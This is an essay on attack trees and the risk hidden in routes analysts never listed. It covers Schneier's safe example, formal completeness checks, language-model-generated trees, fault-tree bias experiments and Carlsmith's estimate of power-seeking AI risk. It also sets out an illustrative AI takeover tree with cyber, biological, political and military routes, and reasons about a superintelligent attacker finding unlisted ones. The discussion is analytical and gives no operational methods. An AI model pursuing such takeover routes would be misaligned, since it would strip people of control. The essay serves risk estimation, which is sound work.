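# Incomplete attack trees and the probability of unlisted routes for superhuman attackers

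## Attack trees and the routes missing from them

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The goal is the root, drawn at the top, and the branches below divide it into steps simple enough for an analyst to judge separately. Security analysts draw attack trees to find the weak points of a system, compare defences and estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. A tree contains only the attacks the analysts thought of, so every figure they compute from it leaves out the attacks they missed. This gap may be small for a bank vault and an ordinary burglar, but very large when the attacker is an artificial intelligence that plans better than the people who drew the tree.

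*Attack Trees*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), brought the method to a wide readership of programmers. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as popular in industry and academia, with commercial software for drawing the trees and computing their values. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counted more than 30 related methods that also break complex scenarios down into simple actions.

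### The safe

Schneier's example is a physical safe, which the attacker wants to open. Schneier (1998), in *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, a patent that he filed in December 1996, sets out the same tree as an outline:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Convince the installer to install it improperly
  - Learn the combination (OR)
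    - Find it written down
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR)
      - Bribe that person
      - Blackmail that person
      - Threaten that person
      - Eavesdrop on a conversation (AND)
        - Listen to the conversation
        - Convince someone to state the combination in it

A leaf is a node with nothing below it, and it stands for something the attacker does. The attacker needs only one child of an OR node but every child of an AND node. Eavesdropping is an AND node in the safe tree, because listening to a conversation is useless unless somebody states the combination. A route is a set of steps that is enough to reach the root. The safe tree has nine leaves but eight routes, because the two leaves under eavesdropping work only as a pair.

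### How values pass up the tree

An analyst gives each leaf a value and then works out the values of the nodes above. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. Cutting the safe open and bribing its owner are the two possible routes to the root under the leaf values in Schneier's article, so a defender knows which attacks to prevent. The analyst can work out other yes-or-no properties, such as whether an attack needs special equipment, the same way.

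An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because an attacker who wants to save money takes the cheapest alternative, while an AND node costs the sum of its children. In the patent, eavesdropping costs $60,000, because it requires both listening to the conversation ($20,000) and getting someone to state the combination ($40,000). Threats cost $20,000, less than eavesdropping, bribery ($60,000) or blackmail ($100,000), so getting the combination from a person costs $20,000. Learning the combination also costs $20,000, since finding it written down costs $75,000. Cutting the safe open is the cheapest way in, so the root has the same cost, $10,000.

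The article uses other figures to test a defence. In this example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest such attack would then cost only $60,000, which Schneier takes to be the price of hiring thugs to make threats. The attacker would switch to threats, so raising the price of a bribe above $60,000 gives no further benefit.

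For probabilities, the usual starting assumption is that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. The probability of an AND node is then the product of its children's probabilities. For an OR node the analyst works out the chance that every alternative fails and subtracts it from 1:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

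The patent also gives illustrative success probabilities for the safe. Listening succeeds 60% of the time and getting someone to state the combination 20%, so eavesdropping, which requires both, succeeds 12% of the time. With bribery at 25% and blackmail and threats at 15% each, the chance of getting the combination from a person is 52%. A 30% chance of finding it written down raises the chance of learning the combination to 67%. Picking the lock (70%), cutting the safe open (80%) and improper installation (15%) bring the chance of opening the safe to 98%. Schneier prescribes adding the probabilities at OR nodes with independent children, but this is a fair approximation only when the probabilities are small; in this tree, picking and cutting alone would add up to 150%.

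Many analysts instead give an OR node the highest probability among its children. Oliveira and colleagues note that this is the common rule when the metric is the highest probability of a successful attack, because practitioners assume that the attacker will choose the step with the best chance. This rule suits an attacker who gets one attempt, while the formula above suits one who can try every route. Under either rule, the result is no more exact than the leaf values, which are often coarse. For example, the experiments in *strideSEA* (2025), a security evaluation method, set low, moderate and high likelihood at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

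### Attacks that nobody listed

Schneier calls the safe tree a sample, "and an incomplete one at that", and asks his readers how many other attacks they can think of. One attack missing from the tree is to pour liquid nitrogen on the metal and then hit it with a hammer, which Shostack (2014) describes in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling.

Schneier recommends building a tree by listing every attack you can think of against a goal, having someone else add more, and repeating this, possibly over several months. This process does find neglected routes. Users of PGP, an e-mail encryption program, worried about the length of their encryption keys, but Schneier's tree for PGP included several attacks that were much easier than breaking the encryption. He concedes that even then "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

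A route missing from one attack tree is also missing from every larger tree that includes it. Schneier recommends that analysts reuse finished trees in this way, and he fits the safe tree into a tree for reading someone's messages. An analyst who does so needs only the value at the root of the safe tree and never looks at its branches.

The effect of omitting a route depends on the result the analyst wants. A finding that an attack is possible still holds if the tree omits other routes, because one workable route is enough, but a finding that it is impossible holds only if the tree includes every route. An unlisted attack on the safe that cost $50,000 would not change the $10,000 minimum cost at the root, but one that cost $5,000 would halve it. If the attacker can try every route, an unlisted route with any independent chance of success makes the true probability of a successful attack higher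 than the computed one.

In the patent, Schneier considers it unreasonable to assume that a tree contains every possible attack, so he adds a child named "Unknown attack" in three places: under the root, under learning the combination and under getting it from a person. All three parent nodes are OR nodes. A forgotten alternative makes the attack easier, whereas an extra child under an AND node would make it harder by adding a step for the attacker to complete.

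The analyst estimates the probability and cost of an unknown attack from how long the search for attacks has lasted and how sure he is that he has missed none. After a short search he should set the probability high and the cost low, and after a long search that leaves him confident he should do the opposite. The estimates therefore depend partly on how thorough he thinks he has been, and people's judgements of their own thoroughness are systematically biased.

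### A takeover tree with a residual branch

The same construction can represent the risk that an AI system takes over, meaning that it gains a control over human affairs which people cannot win back. The numbers in the example that follows are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. The root is a takeover by a given AI system. It is an OR node with four listed routes, cyber, biological, political and military, and the system's chances of success by them are 2%, 1%, 3% and 1%. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

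1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 0.068, or 6.8%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, since a system that can succeed by one route is probably more able to succeed by another, but it makes little difference with numbers this small. However much the routes overlap, the chance that at least one succeeds is between 3%, the chance of the most likely route, and 7%, the sum of the chances of all four.

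Now let the root have a fifth child, with the label "all other routes", which stands for everything that the analysts did not list. This is the residual branch. Its probability, r, is the residual probability: the chance that the given attacker succeeds by at least one unlisted route. If the unlisted routes are independent of the listed ones, then

total = 1 − (1 − 0.068)(1 − r).

At r = 1% the total is 7.8%, and most of the risk comes from the four routes in the tree. The total rises to 53% at r = 50%, where the four listed routes hardly affect it. The last column of the table shows the result under the maximum rule, which applies to an attacker who makes one attempt by the best available route. In that column, r is the chance of success by the best unlisted route.

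| Residual probability r | Total if the attacker can try every route | Total if the attacker takes only the best route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 3% |
| 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 90% | 91% | 90% |

The two rules give different totals when r is small, but nearly the same total when r is large, because r then makes up almost all of it.

An analyst who leaves out the residual branch is still making an estimate, because the tree's total is the same as if the branch were included with r = 0. Reporting 6.8% as the whole risk therefore assumes that the attacker has no chance of success outside the four listed routes, an assumption few analysts would defend if they had to write it down.

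The formula also shows how much it helps to know the listed routes better. If all four chances were twice as high as the analysts believed, the total without a residual would rise from 6.8% to 13%. If the analysts were right about those chances but r were 10% instead of 0, the total would be 16%. At r = 50%, defences that halved the chance of every listed route would lower the total only from 53% to 52%, unless they also obstructed some unlisted routes.

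### An attacker more capable than the analysts

The residual probability r depends on the attacker as well as the system, because a workable route has to exist outside the tree and the attacker has to find it and carry it out. For a weak attacker, r may be low even if the system has many overlooked routes.

Schneier insists that analysts combine an attack tree with knowledge about the attacker. Organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and are willing to go to jail, terrorists are willing to die, and bored graduate students usually avoid bribery and blackmail. For attackers like these, the analyst uses their skill, money and tolerance of risk to decide which branches of an existing tree deserve attention.

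A superintelligence is an AI system far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning attacks. Analysts can't fully model such an attacker by selecting branches from an existing tree. It might succeed by a route they had listed but marked as hopeless, which they can allow for by raising the value of that leaf. It might also find a route that no human has conceived. The tree has no leaf for that route, so the analysts can account for it only in r.

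Schneier's way of setting the value is also less reliable here. A long search that turns up nothing new is good evidence that people of similar ability would find nothing new either, but weaker evidence about a much more capable searcher. How much weaker depends on how r changes with the attacker's capability. r is not necessarily high for a very capable attacker, because even such an attacker cannot find a route that does not exist, and some conditions may block every route, listed or not.

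In the invented example, the four listed routes would be a fair guide to the risk if r were 1%, but nearly irrelevant to the total if r were 50%. How large is r when the attacker is a superintelligence? And how useful is an attack tree if r is large, or if nobody can estimate it?

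## How routes go missing when a tree is built

The size of r depends partly on how the analysts built the tree. They choose a root, divide it into children, look for other ways to achieve each node, strike out what cannot happen and eventually stop, and they can lose routes at every step. Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022), in *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, argue that researchers have largely overlooked how trees are built. Engineers have established methods for describing the target and formal methods for analysing a finished tree, but most studies known to Nishihara and colleagues give no detailed guidance on how to break an attack down or check whether the breakdown is valid.

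### Choosing and dividing the root

In Shostack's step-by-step instructions for building a tree, the root can be an attacker's goal or a component of the system. If it is a component, its children are the things that can go wrong with it, and a component without a tree gets no analysis. If it is a goal, the tree covers only that goal. For example, a tree for opening a safe has no branch for stealing a copy of the document inside, because that attack doesn't open the safe. Shostack warns that analysts without the right set of roots can miss entire groups of attacks.

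He suggests several ways to divide the root. One is by what the attacker works on (physical access, software or people). Another is by stage of the product's life, from design and production to distribution, use and disposal. Analysts who divide by stage will soon consider tampering during delivery. Those who divide by target could file the same attack under physical access, but none of their headings would remind them of it.

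Shostack's sample tree for entering a building has branches for doors, windows, walls and "other means". The "other means" branch has just three children: the fire escape, the roof and another tenant's part of the building. Its computed value would therefore include nothing for unlisted ways in, although its name suggests a residual branch.

He also reprints a tree of workplace fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and praises it because it comes from experience in finding and exposing fraud. But a kind of fraud that nobody ever exposed could not have entered the tree this way.

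### Looking for other ways, and stopping

At each node, the analyst asks whether the same thing could happen in another way. Shostack recommends several aids, including lists of attackers, libraries of known attacks, literature reviews and STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat such as spoofing and tampering. The analyst cannot use them to work out how many children a node should have. An analyst who asks how to open the safe without the combination may not think of the liquid nitrogen and the hammer. If the team stops before finding every route, the tree will still look finished.

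A reader can spot some gaps in a tree because half of a pair is present. Shostack reviewed a diagram by the security specialist Ivan Ristić of threats to SSL, a protocol for encrypting web connections. It had an entry for secure implementation on the client side but none for the server, and a large branch for server configuration but nothing similar for the client. Shostack also noticed that the diagram lacked a whole set of attacks that use patterns in encrypted traffic to work out where on a site someone is. He had to know about these attacks already, because he could not have inferred them from the diagram's structure.

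### Routes out of scope and routes marked impossible

Analysts also leave out attacks they know about. Shostack's example is an attacker who rapidly cools a computer's main memory and removes it from the machine. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when cold, so the attacker may be able to read them. A word processor company may regard this as a problem for the operating system, whose maker may regard it as a problem for the hardware. Shostack notes that many attacks in a tree end up under the heading "there's no way for us to fix that".

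Drawing a tree of only the problems a company can fix is sensible for deciding who should repair what, but it gives a poor estimate of the chance of a successful attack. If every company does this, the cooled memory may appear in none of the trees, although the attacker can still use it.

The analyst then prunes the tree by marking nodes that a defence prevents or that duplicate others. Shostack advises marking a prevented attack, for instance with an "I" for impossible, instead of deleting it, so that later readers can see that someone considered it and test whether it really is impossible. A wrong mark can be a serious mistake, because it also rules out an AND node directly above it, however easy the other steps are. A correct mark may also become wrong, because the analyst usually has a particular attacker in mind and somebody may later reuse the tree for a stronger one.

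### Routes hidden by the level of description

Analysts can also miss a route by not breaking a step into smaller ones. Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues (2019), in *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks*, describe an attacker who has to deactivate two alarms. He can disable them one at a time, or shut down the power supply to deactivate both at once. An analyst who treats the alarms as separate devices and never describes their power supply will list only the first method.

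An analyst can also miss routes by assuming that steps must happen in a fixed order. Pinchinat and colleagues' tree for stealing a document yields six sequences of actions. In four of them, the thief enters the building and deactivates the alarm either before or after going through the door. An analyst whose home alarm switches off from outside might assume that deactivation always comes first, and so leave out two of the six sequences even if both would work in the building concerned.

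### Checking a tree against a model

A proof might be able to replace the analysts' own sense that they have finished. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) compares the tree with a mathematical model of the system, made up of a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. A path is a sequence of these moves. Each node of the tree is a goal with a starting condition and an end condition.

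For any node with children, let P be the set of all paths in the model that achieve the node's own goal. Let C be the set of paths that achieve its children's goals in the combination that the node, OR or AND, requires. Audinot and colleagues define four properties:

| Property | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | C ∩ P ≠ ∅ | At least one path achieves both the node's goal and the combination of its children |
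| Under-Match | C ⊆ P | Every path that achieves the combination of children achieves the node's goal |
| Over-Match | C ⊇ P | Every path that achieves the node's goal achieves the combination of children |
| Match | C = P | The two sets of paths are identical |

A missing route is a path that belongs to P but not to C, so a defender needs Over-Match, which rules out such paths. Someone who only wants to find a weakness needs only Under-Match, which ensures that every path in the tree works in the model. Audinot and colleagues expect that trees drawn by people will rarely have the Match property. Experts usually start from example scenarios, which guarantees only Meet.

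The paper's example is a building with two rooms, two locked doors, a camera and a window. The attacker wants to reach the inner room undetected. The root of the tree has two children, entry through the window and entry through the doors, and it has the Match property because the model contains no other way in. The paper then adds a roof window to the model and restricts the two children to cases where the roof window is closed. An attacker who climbs through the open roof window achieves the root's goal without achieving either child, so the root loses Over-Match but keeps Under-Match.

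In *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018), Kammüller proves a theorem called "completeness", a name that is easy to misread. Isabelle is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. In Kammüller's framework, a tree is valid if it breaks the attack into single moves that are possible in the model. His correctness theorem is that if an attack has a valid tree, the attacker can reach the attack's end condition in the model. The completeness theorem is the converse: if the attacker can reach the end condition from a finite, non-empty set of starting states, a valid tree for that attack exists.

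The theorem therefore guarantees at least one valid tree, but the analyst's own tree may not list every route. A tree with one route could be valid even if the model contained a hundred others. A defender can use the theorem in reverse, since an attack with no valid tree cannot succeed in the model. Kammüller uses this to prove that a system for monitoring Alzheimer's patients never changes who owns the data when processing it. Such a proof has to rule out every possible tree, so failing to find one is not enough.

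Pinchinat and colleagues look for attacks missing from a particular tree. They define a missing attack as a path in the model that is not in the tree, never visits a state twice, and starts and ends in the same states as attacks in the tree. If an analyst lists only disabling the first alarm, for example, silencing it through the power supply counts as missing. They leave it to the expert to decide whether such a path is a real attack. The roof window route, as Audinot and colleagues model it, would not count, because it starts with the roof window open and no listed attack starts in that state.

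These checks can also be slow. Audinot and colleagues can test an OR node for all four properties in reasonable time. For AND nodes, they prove that testing Meet or Under-Match is intractable in the worst case, and they give no fast test for Over-Match. Pinchinat and colleagues show that deciding whether a tree is missing any attacks is also intractable in the worst case.

### What the model leaves out

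Even a successful check shows only that the tree contains every attack possible in a model of the system, which may differ from the real system. The cooled memory is an example. Suppose an analyst models a laptop on the assumption, once common among designers, that memory is empty as soon as the power is off. In this model, an attacker can read a secret key from memory only while the laptop is running, and the analyst could correctly prove that a tree of such attacks has Over-Match at every node. On a real laptop, the key survives for a short time after the power goes off, so the tree lacks a route even though the proof contains no error. If the analyst added a state to the model in which the power is off but the memory is still readable, Over-Match would fail, as it did when the building gained a roof window.

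Modellers can allow for some kinds of ignorance. Audinot and colleagues don't specify whether the ordinary window is open, so their analysis covers both cases, but they can do this because they know the window exists. They also describe a tool for generating trees that, in 2017, could model locations and the connections between them but not yet the digital side of a system. A tree that was complete relative to such a model would contain no attack over a computer network.

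Nishihara and colleagues point out that somebody has to prepare the model before the check can begin. The analysts then have to ask whether the model describes everything an attacker could use. For a small, well-documented device, other people can inspect the model and argue about what is missing. A takeover tree covers governments, economies and armed forces, and nobody has a model of these detailed enough for such a check.

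### Where the gap lies in the tree

The effect of a missing alternative depends on its position. Suppose that an AND node has two independent subgoals, and that the attacker has a 10% chance of achieving each by listed means. The node's probability is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

If unlisted alternatives raise the chance of each subgoal to 50%, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%.

Each subgoal has become five times as likely, which makes the node 25 times as likely. With three such subgoals, the node's probability would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%, a factor of 125.

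The analyst could allow for this gap by making each subgoal an OR node with its own residual branch. Each residual branch would need a probability of 44%, because 1 − (0.9 × 0.56) is about 0.5. A single residual branch with a probability of 24%, added as an alternative to the whole AND node, could have the same effect, but that figure is probably harder to guess. Someone looking for alternatives to a whole plan tends to think of entirely new plans and may overlook the familiar plan with one step done differently. If each subgoal has one listed and one unlisted method, the methods combine into four routes, three of them unlisted.

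The 25% figure also depends on the two subgoals being independent. If one unlisted step achieved both, the way shutting down the power deactivates both alarms, the node's probability could be as high as 50%.

Other gaps matter much less. If the two subgoals have chances of 95% and 10%, adding a missing alternative that raises the 95% to 99% raises the node's chance only from 9.5% to 9.9%. A missing requirement instead makes the tree overstate the attacker's chances. This would happen in a variant of the alarm example if a back-up supply restored the power after a short time and the tree left it out.

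### Trees generated by software

Software can suggest far more branches than a team of analysts has time to think of. Audinot and colleagues found that they could not fully automate the generation of trees from system models because the task was too large and complex, so their tool leaves some of the decomposition to an expert. More recent projects use language models, and their coverage figures depend heavily on what the researchers compare the trees with.

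In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) present a system they built that reads an application's source code, lists threats and draws attack trees for them. They measured its coverage against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. They counted a tactic as covered if at least one step in the trees mapped to it. Across seven sample applications, the system covered 98% of the tactics on average, while a single call to the same language model covered 85%. The system also produced about 240 attack steps per application, compared with 87 for the single call.

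A tree can include a step from every tactic and still omit most of the attacks on its target. The coverage figure is also doubtful, since mislabelled steps may account for some of the covered tactics. A panel of language models judged only 29% of the system's mappings defensible, compared with 63% for the single call. Leo and colleagues add that ATT&CK has known gaps for cloud systems, and that models judging a tree may miss the same things as the model that drew it.

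Two features of the system resemble problems with trees built by hand. It listed exactly 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a manufacturing system, so something other than the number of real threats probably determined the total. It also rejects any threat that refers to a component its code scan did not find. This keeps out invented attacks, but it would also exclude a real attack through a component the scan missed.

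Other researchers compare the output with reference attacks. *LLM-Guided Cyber-Physical Attack Path Identification in Smart Grids* (2026) reports the share of generated paths that exactly match a path in a reference set. A model that produced one correct path and missed fifty would score 100%, and a workable path outside the set would count as a failure. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tests whether four language models can reconstruct seven attack graphs, which are networks of attack steps. Every version of the prompt gives the exact number of nodes and connections in the original graph, which Shostack's analyst never knows.

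The number of nodes in a graph is a poor substitute for a reference answer when judging whether the graph is complete. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares graphs made by language models with those made by human experts. Because the evaluators in one exercise already knew the answer, they could judge that a graph with four nodes was too simple but that one with six contained all the essential information.

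Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GARAGE*, used four published real-world attacks on cars as their reference, reconstructing them from technical reports. They asked eight language models to work out attack paths from descriptions of the vehicles that omitted the make and model. The language models could consult a database of 12,786 known vulnerabilities and 140 security incidents, from which the researchers had removed the attack in question. Each language model attempted each case ten times, for a total of 320 runs.

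The models covered the beginning and end of the attacks well but often missed the steps in between. They produced a valid or partly valid step for initial access in 95% of cases and for the final effect on the vehicle in 99%. For execution, the stage at which the attacker gets code to run, they did so in only 15%. The steps they missed mostly depended on the software or hardware of one particular car. In the attack on a Jeep, one step relied on the layout of the car's file system, and no model got it fully right in any of the 80 runs. Another depended on the car's hardware. Two of the models got it right in 9 of their combined 20 runs, and the other six never did.

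The models did best when the reference attack resembled attacks already in the database. For the BMW, 89% of the reference attack matched known patterns, and the average score for a workable path was 66 out of 100. For the Jeep, 39% matched, and the average score was 34. This suggests that the models' trees are most likely to omit whatever is specific to the target.

These scores may overstate or understate what models can do. The models may have read about the attacks in training, and might remember them even with the names of the cars removed. The judge was also one of the eight language models under test. On the other hand, stronger models have appeared since Pi and colleagues ran their tests, and they might recover more of the missing steps. All four references were published attacks, so even a perfect score would not show how many routes remain undiscovered.

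## What people assign to "all other routes"

An analyst who adds a residual branch must choose a probability for it. Schneier would have him base it on how long he has searched and how sure he is that he has missed nothing. Psychologists have tested similar judgements with fault trees, which have the same structure as attack trees but show how a system can break down instead of how someone can attack it. People usually assign too little probability to unlisted causes, although a long list of named ones can lead them to assign too much.

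### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people about a tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the study's wording and results. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused, so their answers added up to 100.

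In one group, 93 students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions warned all three groups that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

A fault whose branch is missing belongs under "all other problems", so that category should grow when the researchers remove a branch. Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to that category and a total of 39.0% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students who saw the tree without those three branches should therefore have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", but they assigned it only 14.0%.

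The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" expected on the pruned tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | Actual rise as a share of the expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
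| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, writes that the mechanics increased the category only half as much as they should have. Their final figure was about half of what it should have been (21.5% against 44.1%), but the increase was closer to two fifths. Heuer also considers the effect much greater for non-mechanics, while Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics clearly did better than the students on the same pruned tree, but they still missed more than half of what had been removed. These figures are rough because there were so few mechanics.

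People assigned the missing percentages to the branches they could see. Students who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% on the full tree. Their estimates for the fuel and engine branches were higher by similar proportions.

The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not that the people with the full tree were right, because the expected figures come from their opinions rather than from repair records. The full tree may also have omitted important faults, in which case 7.8% for "all other problems" was too low.

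An attack tree also differs in that the probabilities of its branches don't have to add up to 100%, so any probability an analyst leaves out of the residual branch may disappear from the total. A second study provides some evidence of this. People who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

### Why the missing branches get too little

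The usual explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come to mind easily. The diagram reminds people only of the faults on the branches it shows. Slovic and colleagues give a similar example from the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods that had never occurred. They seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about.

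A 1988 replication found the same bias in professional managers. The bias shrank when they generated more causes, as one would expect if the missing causes had not come to mind. This supports Schneier's advice to keep adding to the list, but that advice can help only with attacks that somebody can think of.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two rival explanations, one of which was ambiguity about which branch a problem belongs to. For instance, a corroded battery cable could count as a battery problem or a fault in the starting system. Someone whose tree has no branch for the starting system might put the cable under the battery, leaving less for "all other problems" to cover.

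The other rival explanation was credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so anything left out must be rare. If that person is competent, this is a sensible inference and hardly a bias.

Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and sorted them into categories. They concluded that availability broadly threatened estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguous causes or categories made the problem worse. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree should look like.

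Availability also biases analysts who estimate the residual of their own tree, because the routes missing from it are the ones that did not occur to them. They can't avoid this bias by remembering how little they knew, as they could if it came only from trusting the tree's author too much.

Ambiguity matters for the takeover tree because its headings are broad. If an analyst estimates the cyber branch as a whole, the estimate may already allow for cyber methods that nobody has described, in which case r should cover only routes outside all four headings. An analyst who adds up listed cyber methods needs a larger r to cover the unlisted ones. Two analysts could therefore agree on the total risk and still report very different values of r.

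Heuer advises analysts to write down which relevant facts they lack, consider what those facts might be, and adjust their judgement and confidence accordingly. He thinks missing information is probably harder to recognise in intelligence work than in the car experiment, where the mechanics knew the subject and had a well-organised diagram. His advice works only for gaps the analyst can name, and a takeover tree may have others.

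A feeling of certainty is not a good guide to how many routes are left either. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, which imply 99% accuracy, they were right 73% of the time. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, which helped somewhat, but they were still right only 83% of the time when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more. Comparing causes of death is a different task from judging whether a tree is complete, but an analyst should probably not set r at 1% just because he feels 99% sure that he has found every route.

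### Support theory

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why naming the parts of a category raises its judged probability. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

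P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. If A is a broad description that covers A₁ and A₂ without naming them, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those they already knew about more vivid. The support for the parts can therefore add up to more than the support for the whole.

The theory can be applied to the students' answers by taking each branch's percentage on the full tree as its support. Battery, fuel and engine then have a combined support of 53.3, while the other four categories have 46.8. If students had kept all of that support in mind when three of the four lost their names, "all other problems" would have received

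46.8 / (53.3 + 46.8) = 47%.

Students gave the category 14%, which implies a support of only about 8.7, since 8.7 / (53.3 + 8.7) = 14%. On the full tree, the same label had a support of 7.8 and covered far fewer faults. By this measure, students hardly noticed that the category now included the entire starting system, the ignition system and all mischief. For the mechanics, the same calculation gives a rise from 6.0 to about 15, when it should have risen to 44.

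In the car experiments, people also blamed a set of problems for about 30% more failures when it was presented as two branches instead of one, as the theory would predict. But adding detail below a branch made little difference. People who saw only the branch's name could estimate how serious it would look with its faults listed. The theory allows for this, because the support for a whole can equal the support for its parts, but it doesn't predict when naming the parts will matter.

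The results suggest that the number of residual branches in an attack tree could affect the estimate. An analyst might give Schneier's three "Unknown attack" branches more total probability than a single one at the root, even if he knew the same things about the safe in both cases.

### The opposite error

Naming more possibilities can raise an estimate even when each one is remote. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in a salt deposit. He explains why each way radioactivity could escape is improbable, but his listeners may come away thinking they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

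Numbers can have the same effect. Suppose that an analyst lists 100 independent routes and is unwilling to give any of them less than a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, or 63%.

If he splits each route into two and again gives every entry 1%, the total becomes 87%, although the attacker is no more dangerous. If the true chance of each of the original 100 routes were 0.01%, the total would be about 1%.

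This is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many alternatives, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and arrives at a total that is much too high. People rarely do the calculation explicitly, and more often say that something could happen in many ways and conclude that it is likely. This form of argument also appears in the case for expecting an AI takeover.

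The multiple-stage fallacy has the opposite effect, making an event seem too unlikely. Someone divides the event into many steps that must all happen, slightly underestimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. If they won't give any of 100 steps more than a 99% chance, their estimate for the event can't exceed 37%, even if every step is practically certain. In an attack tree, this mistake can make the estimate for a long AND node too low, while slightly overestimating each branch of a long OR node can make its estimate too high.

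Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses the problem as it affects his own estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2070. He divides the argument for catastrophe into roughly these six premises: people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and gain power; they will have strong incentives to do so; safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use; some systems will seek power in harmful ways; this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them to get about 5%.

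Small changes in all six probabilities can change their product a lot. Six premises at 60% each would give 4.7%, but at 70% each they would give 12%. Carlsmith's own probabilities vary between premises. He warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. He also warns that the conclusion might be true even if some of the premises are false. The six premises form a single AND node, so their product leaves out every route to catastrophe that bypasses one of them.

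In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, one reader suspected that the multiple-stage fallacy explained why Carlsmith's estimate was so much lower than his own. Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many things have to go right for it to be true. Another participant pointed out that geopolitical forecasters often divide claims this way because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that a list of fairly plausible paths can mislead as easily as a chain of necessary steps.

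Carlsmith also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well instead of badly, to check whether his probabilities were consistent. An analyst can do something similar with r by estimating it once as a single branch and again as several, such as unlisted routes through software, institutions and physical technology. A large difference between the two estimates would show that they depend on how he drew the tree. It would not show which is more accurate, because a single branch tends to produce an estimate that is too low, and several branches one that is too high.

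### Residuals in published estimates of risk

Carlsmith acknowledges that his 5% is a lower bound, because it counts only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. According to a passage that a commenter quotes in the same discussion, he would probably raise it by "a percentage point or two" to cover power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled" and says that small differences are within the noise. The total would then be 6% or 7%, and scenarios outside the premises would account for 17% to 29% of it.

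He was thinking of scenarios in which people deploy a dangerous system by accident even though it doesn't look attractive to use, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He did not think these made up more than about half of the risk, a much looser limit than his adjustment of one or two points. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not divide the new figure between scenarios that fit the premises and those that don't.

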